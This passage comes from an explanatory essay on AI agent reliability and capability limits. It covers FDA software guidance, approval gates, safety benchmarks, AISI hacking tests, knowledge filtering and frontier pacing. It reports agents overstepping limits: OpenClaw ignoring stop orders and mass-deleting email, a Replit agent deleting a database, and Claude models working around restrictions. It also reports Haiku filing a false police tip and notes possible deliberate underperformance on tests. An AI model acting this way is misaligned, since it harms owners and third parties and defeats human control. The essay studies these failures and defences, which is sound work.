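- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because FDA (2026) considers the professional unlikely to have enough time for the review. The agency's 2022 guidance also excluded such software under the third condition. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the new version removes that wording, but Hardian Health warns in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* against concluding that urgent advice is now exempt. A small change in what software does can determine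 whether FDA oversees it as a device.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicts the risk within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for long-term back pain | Recommends care for back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death in the 90 days and year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate care |

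An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. A company can still sell software that gives urgent advice, but it may have to do more work to get FDA clearance or approval first. It could avoid that work by removing the urgent function and selling the rest. Doctors might then assume that the software would warn them about an emergency, when the company had deliberately left that warning out.

The FDA has a good reason for treating urgent advice differently, because people rely more on automated suggestions when they have little time. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. Removing the urgent function prevents only the first error. A doctor who expects an alert may still fail to act without one, so a company that removes the function should make its absence obvious on the screen and test whether doctors notice it is missing.

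Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption, even if the decision is not urgent. FDA lists an app that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes as an example of a device. But the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software, and the law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance does not directly address medical chatbots. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that health chatbots for the public may need a safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do, and should at least pass an outside test on emergencies.

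## Agents with smaller models, shorter memory or fewer permissions

A medical chatbot gives advice, and the patient decides whether to follow it. A language-model agent carries out its own decisions, for example by deleting files, sending messages or submitting forms, so its owner may notice a mistake only after it has caused damage.

An agent has a language model that chooses each step, tools such as a web browser or an email program, and permissions that determine what it may do with those tools. It also has a context window, a limited working memory that holds all the text the model can read at one time. An ordinary program sends the contents of the window to the model, which outputs a command such as "search the inbox". The program runs the command, adds the result to the window and repeats the process until the model indicates that the task is finished or someone stops it.

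A fault in one part of an AI system can spread to the others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong even though no single part seems to have failed.

### How an email agent lost its instructions

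In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but in her real one it started deleting mail in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

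Yue's explanation was that her large inbox had triggered "compaction", in which an agent shortens its own history to make room for more. The steps below use invented numbers, including a context window of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and emails of 500 tokens each.

1. The owner's instruction enters the window as an ordinary chat message of about 30 tokens.
2. The agent reads the inbox, and every email goes into the same window. After nearly 400 emails, the window is almost full.
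3. The program has a language model summarise everything so far in about 2,000 tokens.
4. The summary replaces the original messages, and the agent carries on from the summary.

The summary is a hundredth of the length of the history, so it must leave out nearly everything. Clearing out old email looks like the purpose of the conversation, and waiting for approval can be mistaken for a detail. OpenClaw's commands still mentioned a cut-off date and a list of emails to keep, so it had retained some of the history.

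Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to saving a photograph as a JPEG, which discards detail, and notes that early memories get hazier with each compaction. If a rule has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. A short test would rarely reveal the problem, since a small inbox may never fill the context window.

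Compaction does not fully explain what happened, because Yue's orders to stop were new and should still have been in the model's context window if it received them. The program may not have passed them on while it was running commands, but that is a guess. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the word "stop" by itself. Her messages contained other words too. If the readers were right, OpenClaw had an emergency control, but it required wording too exact to help someone in a panic.

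### Enforcing approval outside the model

After the incident, the agent added Yue's rule to a memory file that survives compaction. This is better than leaving the rule in the chat, but the rule only works if the model obeys it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

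It is safer to put the rule in a separate program, often called a gate. The model can send a request to delete 40 emails, but only the gate has the password that allows deletion. The gate holds the request, shows Yue the list and deletes the emails if she agrees. If compaction had erased her instruction, she would have received an unexpected request and could have refused it. The gate applies the same rule to every deletion, so it does not need a record of the conversation.

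Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted computer account. They want the rules turned into gates that the agent cannot waive. In Yue's case, this would have limited the agent's authority without reducing its ability, since nothing had to be removed from the inbox that evening.

A confirmation step protects only against actions that have to go through it. OpenClaw deleted the emails by running commands on Yue's computer, so a confirmation box in her email app might have made no difference. A confirmation step is also weak if the agent decides when to use it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's web agent, Operator, made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. And if the agent has to ask about every email separately, the owner will probably start approving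 requests without reading them.

Some commenters on Yue's case suggested having another copy of OpenClaw watch the first. Suppose an agent breaks the approval rule in 4 per cent of sessions and a monitor misses 4 per cent of violations. If their mistakes were independent, a violation would get through in 0.16 per cent of sessions. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together. If the monitor missed half of the agent's violations because it shared the same weaknesses, a violation would get through in 2 per cent of sessions, more than twelve times as often. A simple gate is less likely to fail for the same reason as the model.

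Short memory can also protect an agent. Pan and colleagues describe research in which attackers planted false entries in an agent's memory, and those entries later steered its actions. An assistant that starts each session with an empty memory cannot carry such an entry into the next one. Owners can keep this protection without losing their safety rules by storing the rules where neither compaction nor the agent can change them.

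### Smaller models in the same job

Owners often switch an agent to a smaller model because it is cheaper and faster. Smaller models generally seem less safe in the same job, although most of the evidence comes from comparing models that differ in more than size.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested each of 72 models as the controller of a simulated robot in a patient's room. The room contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, and the robot had 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. The researchers gave each model 270 harmful orders, one at a time, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient medication labelled for another. The model could refuse or send the robot a plan. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response violated the American Medical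 Association's ethical principles, and the researchers checked 45 of the responses by hand.

On average, the models violated the principles in response to 54.4 per cent of the 270 orders. The median was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among open-weight models, safety depended mainly on size and release date, so replacing a recent large model with an older small one probably reduces safety on both counts.

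The test mainly measures resistance to misuse, but competence may matter too. A nurse who mixes up two patients could order the wrong medication, and the robot's model would need to notice the mismatch before it could refuse. Nakao and Takemoto found that models had more trouble refusing plausible orders, such as adjusting a device or delaying an emergency response, than openly destructive ones. The test does not distinguish cases where a model missed the danger from cases where it saw the danger and obeyed anyway. Researchers could check this by asking each model separately whether the order was safe.

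Fourteen models that developers had trained further on medical material were not significantly safer overall than the general models they came from. Adding a reminder to the prompt helped the least safe models only modestly. Refusing everything would not be a good solution either, so the test also included harmless rewrites of all 270 orders to check whether the models would carry them out.

An owner can also compress a model, for instance by storing its parameters with less precision ("quantisation") or by training a small model to imitate a large one ("distillation"). These methods could affect safety differently from choosing a model that was small from the start. A distilled model might copy the larger model's refusals without its understanding of why an order is dangerous, so evidence about the original can be misleading about the copy. Neither Nakao and Takemoto nor Rabanser and colleagues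 designed their studies to compare a model with a compressed copy of itself. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to an agent's model, prompt or tools and retesting whatever the change affects.

### Knowing when it does not know

A weaker agent can avoid many errors if it recognises the tasks it cannot do. It must be well calibrated, and it must decline to answer or ask for help when its confidence is low.

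The number of wrong answers a model gives depends on how much it knows and how often it guesses:

wrong answers = questions the model cannot answer correctly × share at which it guesses

The table applies this to 100 questions, using invented figures for a model before and after a developer limits its knowledge.

| Model | Correct | Guesses when it cannot answer | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
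| Full knowledge | 70 | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Limited knowledge, same habits | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Limited knowledge, more cautious | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |

If the limited model keeps guessing at the same rate, it gives ten more wrong answers. To prevent this, the developer must cut the model's guessing rate from 50 to 30 per cent. Abstentions then rise from 15 to 35, so someone must be able to handle more than twice as many referred questions. Pan and colleagues consider a system reliable when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or calls a person, which makes sense as long as the person can answer in time.

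### Does reliability improve with ability?

Rabanser and colleagues examined calibration and several other kinds of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent may issue refunds or change bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing.

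| Quality | What the researchers measured | Newer models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts go the same way | Little improvement | Often no better, or worse |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail or wording changes | Modest gains on rewording; most models already coped well with tool failures | Generally better |
| Predictability | Whether confidence indicates success | Calibration clearly better; separating successes from failures better only on τ-bench | Calibration generally better |
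| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how badly | Markedly fewer violations | Generally better |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years in which the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall score leaves out safety because averaging could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

Smaller models often did as well as larger ones on consistency, or better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. The way they score consistency may also contribute. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for consistent outcomes is:

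consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it either succeeds every time or fails every time. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A small model could therefore get a high score by failing the same tasks every time. An owner can give those tasks to someone else, but consistent failure is no reason to prefer the small model for the whole job.

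An owner may not know which tasks to check even when an agent is well calibrated. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence in each. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the tasks it fails as for those it completes. If a person takes over 30 tasks at random, the agent will still fail about 14 of the other 70. Now suppose the agent reports 95 per cent confidence in 70 tasks and 45 per cent in the other 30, and both figures are accurate. Its overall success rate is the same, but if a person takes over the 30 doubtful tasks, the agent will fail only 3.5 of the rest on average. The ability to separate likely successes from likely failures is called discrimination. Discrimination did not noticeably improve on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it.

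The researchers asked the agents how confident they were only after the agents had finished their tasks. Those answers can help an owner decide whether to use a report the agent has written, but they come too late to prevent it from wrongly emptying an inbox. An agent that is well calibrated after a task might still misjudge its chances of success beforehand.

These findings have other limits. The researchers used only two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do, and only one supporting program for each. A language model judged the safety violations. The researchers also excluded 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Models looked much better calibrated on the remaining 26, since a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident.

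Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring agents to be more reliable as they gain autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful when someone reviews its work, but unacceptable when its decisions take effect immediately.

### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted in ways they should not have on real servers and websites, including websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal and the cases significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. Outsiders cannot easily check its assessment because it did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

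When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". In these cases, the restriction reduced what Claude was allowed to do, but the task stayed the same. Claude was capable enough to look for another route, so tightening the restriction in its instructions might only have given it another obstacle.

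In the best-known case, by contrast, the model did not have to bypass any restriction. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. Haiku wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page gave no description. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

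The police first learned of the tip from Anthropic in October. They found that it had been marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to them. Haiku may not have understood that the form would reach real investigators, or it may have understood and completed its task anyway. One incident also cannot show whether a larger model would have behaved better.

If a program blocks only a list of forbidden actions, an agent can still take any action the list's writers did not think of. If the test program had blocked every submission except those on an approved list, the tip would not have reached the police, whatever Haiku understood. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This prevents further harm to outside websites, but tests on copies of web pages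 may reveal less about how agents behave on the real web.

Microsoft has proposed a rule on persistence in a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI, published in September 2026. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and ranks human control above finishing the task, THE Journal reported that month. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about keeping control of future systems. The draft also bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft has asked for feedback on it, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development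 from 2027.

The rule is sensible, but a model may find it hard to tell a restriction from an ordinary fault. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness test rewards agents that recover from tool failures, including failed authentication. Trying again is often right when a login system has broken down but wrong when the agent isn't allowed access, and the two cases can produce similar error messages. Developers who train agents to overcome faults could therefore make them more likely to keep trying to get past restrictions, unless they also teach them when to stop. Clear error messages would help, for example ones stating that access needs a person's approval.

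Failing a task is also safe only if someone finds out. An agent that gives up on paying an invoice should report that it did not pay, so that its owner can. If the agent marks the job as finished or stops without reporting anything, following the rule could lead to a missed payment instead of a wrong one.

### What permissions can and cannot contain

Approval gates work well against unwanted actions but do little when an agent fails to act. In an invented example, an email agent makes 1,000 deletions and should also alert its owner to 100 urgent messages. A larger model makes 10 wrong deletions and misses 5 urgent messages, while a smaller one makes 30 wrong deletions and misses 15. The owner reviews the deletions before they go through and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones.

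| Agent | Wrong deletions that go through | Urgent messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, no gate | 10 | 5 |
| Larger model with gate | 2 | 5 |
| Smaller model, no gate | 30 | 15 |
| Smaller model with gate | 6 | 15 |

With a gate, the smaller model causes fewer wrong deletions than the larger model without one. It still misses three times as many urgent messages as the larger model, because the gate checks only the actions the agent attempts and can't correct a failure to send an alert. An owner who looks only at deletions might conclude that the smaller model was safe.

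Taking away the robot attendant's ability to pick up objects would stop it from stealing drugs, but would also stop it from fetching water. No reduction in its permissions would make it respond to an alarm that someone had told it to ignore. The hospital would need another way to get the alarm answered, such as signaling the nurses directly.

Permission gates may also become less reliable when one agent delegates work to another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which some groups of agents broke more authorisation rules as a task passed through more levels of delegation, even when they completed more of the work. A company should therefore check permissions at the point where an action takes effect, whichever agent requests it.

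Gates around irreversible actions are well justified even without precise failure rates, because a gate can stop a bad deletion whether the cause is forgetting, poor judgement or a wrong goal. The effects of shorter memory and smaller models are harder to measure. Yue's inbox is a single incident, and the large studies compare models that differ in age and training as well as size. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to identify causes, but do not calculate failure rates from them because they do not know how much people used the systems. A better test would run the same agent on the same large inbox many times, changing only the size of its context window, the compression of its model or the gate. Researchers would need to count wrong deletions, missed urgent messages and requests for approval.

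## Limits that reduce risk

The best protection against people who would use a model to attack others is for the model to lack the ability to carry out the attack. An approval gate protects an agent's owner from the agent's mistakes, but it does not protect a company whose network someone else attacks with the same model, because the attacker will not install the gate.

The strongest case for capability limits is that some harms require a high level of ability. A system below that level cannot cause them, whatever its goals and whoever is using it. The same limit therefore covers both misuse and misalignment, and nobody has to work out beforehand which is more likely. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms caused by a lack of ability. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian does harm because it is not capable enough, and limiting it further makes things worse.

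### What older models could not do

The difference can be sharp in hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one. According to AISI, that network was small and weakly defended, and the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

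AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes results on Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security controls and no way in planted by its builders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run. Twelve runs is a small sample, but it puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in those conditions above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

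*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that helped the models. They ran without the safeguards that apply in public use. Automated protection software was on, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the software lacked recent updates, and the network was smaller and tidier than a real company's. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models could do better with improved supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a bigger budget would not be hard to find.

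The test shows that the ability exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an attack on a well-defended company would succeed. OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems by itself, or can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. While Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

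A cap at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have removed the danger. The security firm Irregular had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On the hard challenges, Sol succeeded 17 per cent of the time and Astra 39 per cent, and neither solved any in the top category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. (Sol did slightly worse on the easy challenges, at 14 per cent, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.) On the hard challenges, a cap at Sol's level would have cut the success rate by more than half but still left an attacker with plenty to use.

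A model's score also depends on the software around it. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that cheap supporting software then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Capping a model therefore may not cap what people can do with it, so developers should test it with the best supporting software available.

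### Removing dangerous knowledge

It is hard to remove only a model's hacking ability. AISI sees this ability increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer who wanted a model that could not hack would probably have to make it worse at programming. People would still use it to write software, and that software would have more bugs.

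Biological weapons are a better candidate for capability limits, because making one takes specialist facts that most users never need. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that such limits should hold in every context, so they want developers to treat capability control as a separate aim from alignment. An aligned model responds differently depending on context, because the same answer may be suitable in a classroom and dangerous elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a lesson. A hard limit would prevent the model from giving detailed help with making a pathogen deadlier, whatever reason the user gave.

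A developer can impose the limit at any of three layers, each with its own weaknesses.

| Layer | Methods | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filter out dangerous text, select only useful text, or generate artificial text | The developer must catch nearly everything; the model may work out the rest from harmless text; a mistake means retraining |
| Trained model | Train it to refuse, make it unlearn, or train it against attacks | The ability often survives in hidden form; the model may refuse harmless requests |
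| Deployed system | Filter requests and answers, monitor the model's reasoning, control what information reaches which tool | Attackers can get round the filters, and the ability is still there behind them |

Filtering dangerous documents out of training data is hard. Suppose, for illustration, that a training set has 100 million documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It removes 9,900 dangerous documents and about a million harmless ones. The other hundred dangerous documents get through, and nobody can say beforehand whether they are enough to teach a model the subject. A stricter filter would miss fewer but remove more harmless text, much of it probably ordinary biology.

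Removing knowledge from a finished model is easier in one respect, because developers need only some examples of what they want it to lose. Unlearning methods use a "forget set" of these examples and a "retain set" of material the model should keep. Developers can't easily check that the knowledge is gone, because it can re-emerge later. They can prepare for this by attacking the model during training and adjusting it whenever an attack works, but that takes a lot of computing power.

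The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out biology text that might help someone build a weapon. When they tried to restore the knowledge by training on such text, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added only after training. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

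That last result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover work close to the dangerous subject, so vaccine researchers and others in nearby fields are the people most likely to miss the removed text. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger model may learn more from whatever the filter misses. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or a search tool found it, so giving a filtered model open web search undoes part of the benefit of filtering.

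Later in 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried to deal with imperfect filters in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their method steers dangerous knowledge into one set of the model's parameters during training, and the developer then deletes that set. When some of the dangerous text was mislabelled, this gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping the rest, though again in small models. However, Siddiqui and colleagues cite work suggesting that removing all the dangerous text may make a model harder to control later, because its representation of what it should avoid is poorly developed.

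Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that developers should combine all three layers. This seems right for biology, because filtering makes the knowledge hard to restore, and a filter on the deployed system can catch some of what a search tool returns.

### Refusals and defenders

A common objection is that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers. An engineer checking her own company's network asks the same questions as someone trying to break into it. If the model refuses, she may well stop there and leave a weakness unfixed, while the attacker rewords the request or moves to a model without safeguards.

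The usual answer is to check who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets people who do defensive security work verify their identity and then get help that the ordinary service might refuse. AISI's test is a small example of the same principle, because AISI worked with the safeguards off, which members of the public cannot do, and its results helped defenders. Zorz reports that after the results came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review their risk assessments.

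Limiting sensitive security help to verified users can prevent most misuse while still helping most honest users. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for such help, 980 from honest people and 20 from attackers. Refusing them all would deny help to 980 honest people, and answering them all would help 20 attackers. If verification lets through 90 per cent of the honest people and 5 per cent of the attackers, the model helps 882 honest people and one attacker.

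The figures depend on how good the checks are. An employee of a large bank can easily prove where she works, but an independent researcher in a country with poor records may be among the 98 honest users whom the scheme turns away. Independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies miss. Attackers can also steal verified accounts. AISI's access shows that a developer can safely give an unrestricted model to one vetted institution, but vetting one institution is much easier than vetting thousands of individuals.

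Verification is also a poor fit for some subjects. Many people defend computer networks and need to know how attacks work. Very few people have a good reason to make a pathogen deadlier, so refusing everyone does far less harm in that field than in network security.

### Trusting a system because it is unable

People can trust an AI system not to do something if it is unable to do it. Similarly, a shop doesn't need evidence of a night watchman's honesty to leave him alone with a safe if he doesn't have the combination. To rely on a system's inability, people need to know only what it can do when it tries as hard as it can, whereas relying on its good intentions requires knowing how it will behave in situations that no test has covered, including ones where it could do wrong without anyone noticing.

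It is still hard to establish that a model cannot do a task. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's easier network, a tester who tried only three times would have had a 34 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Better supporting software can also turn failure into success, as Booz Allen found, and a model might deliberately do badly on the test. Evidence of inability goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool or trains the model further.

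One proposal is for developers to build systems that are very good within one domain but too weak outside it to do catastrophic damage, instead of trying to align a system that can do anything. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already fits this description. It has helped biologists a great deal without raising fears that it will seize power. Similarly, a system for drug research would not need to know about politics or be good at persuasion.

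To judge such a system, a developer would ask how large its effects could become, both inside and outside the domain, and whether people could stop them in time. The limits would need to be tighter outside the domain, where the developer has less control. If the developer could not put a firm limit on the effects, being able to interrupt the system would matter more. The developer would need to understand the domain well, so the proposal excludes some tempting uses, such as having a machine do all AI safety research. A narrower piece of that research might still qualify if people could check the results.

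The proposal is commercially unattractive because general systems are worth more money. It may also be technically difficult, since solving a very hard problem in one field may require a kind of reasoning that works in every field. The boundary would then have to come from the tools and permissions around the system. Restricting a system to one domain also does not prevent mistakes within that domain, which can kill people in driving, medicine and safety-critical software.

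Limiting an AI system's capability works best where someone can check the output before it affects anyone. A chemist can test a predicted protein shape in the laboratory, so a wrong prediction wastes some time and materials.

### Slowing the most capable models

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about limiting their own most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a second essay on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier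 before using it for research into making future models more capable.

Delaying a model that nobody uses yet, unlike weakening one already in use, leaves existing services as capable as they were. No hospital or car depends on Anthropic's next model, for example. The drawbacks are that the model's benefits arrive later and revenue may go to a competitor.

The main criticism is that the delay will achieve very little. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives forecasts from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest model themselves for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

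| Measure | Forecast by | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
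| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

The delays are short because research continues during them. Anthropic's scientists can keep running experiments while the big training run waits, and a company that is not allowed to use its newest model can use the previous one, which is only slightly behind. Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate and says the waiting-period forecasts are very uncertain. The two sets of forecasts agree fairly well, but this is weak support for either because they come from the same model.

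Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. By these forecasts, his own proposals would fall well short of that. But another purpose of the six-week delay was to give Anthropic time to work on security and alignment before training a stronger model, and the forecast does not measure how much that work achieved. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) said that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

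The deeper disagreement is about whether slowing down is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the technology first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop.

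### A ceiling measured by perplexity

Companies that want to agree on a limit need some way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, then:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes a proposal under which companies would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal computer code that it keeps out of the training data. According to the article, this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. If those losses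 use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is useful for setting capability limits because companies already track it and it is available before the later stages of training, so it gives an early indication of how strong a model is likely to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a commenter from METR, which evaluates AI models, who thinks limiting perplexity is better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently.

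Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and three objections. The first is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that models learn to solve science problems and write code in this stage. The table shows some of his figures, from *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary. The index is Anthropic's own measure of general capability.

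| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit and o3 would not have, although o3 was more capable on this index. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

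Kaplan also argues that developers could change the measured perplexity by organising training or formatting the test differently. He predicts that if they could not improve the part of training that perplexity measures, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". They would clearly have an incentive to do so. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to satisfy its test without doing what people wanted, so a limit that pushed developers towards it might replace a competence problem with an alignment problem.

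Each company measures its loss on its own private code, so the figures are not directly comparable. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's two essays on the subject names an outside body to check them. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have outside evaluators work inside the companies.

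His first objection seems decisive against using perplexity as the only limit, but it is much weaker against using perplexity as a warning. A company whose new model predicts text unusually well could plan to test it for longer before starting reinforcement learning, even if its perplexity figures weren't comparable with any rival's.

### When a cap helps

These cases, together with the failures in driving, weapons and medicine, suggest five conditions for a helpful cap: the harm depends on the ability the cap removes, the system's job shrinks to match, the fallback works, users know about the limit, and no worse substitute takes over. A cap need not meet all five. If a misdirected system could do enough damage, a cap can be worthwhile even if the job stays the same, as in the harm model. For ordinary systems, though, a cap that fails even one condition can make things worse.

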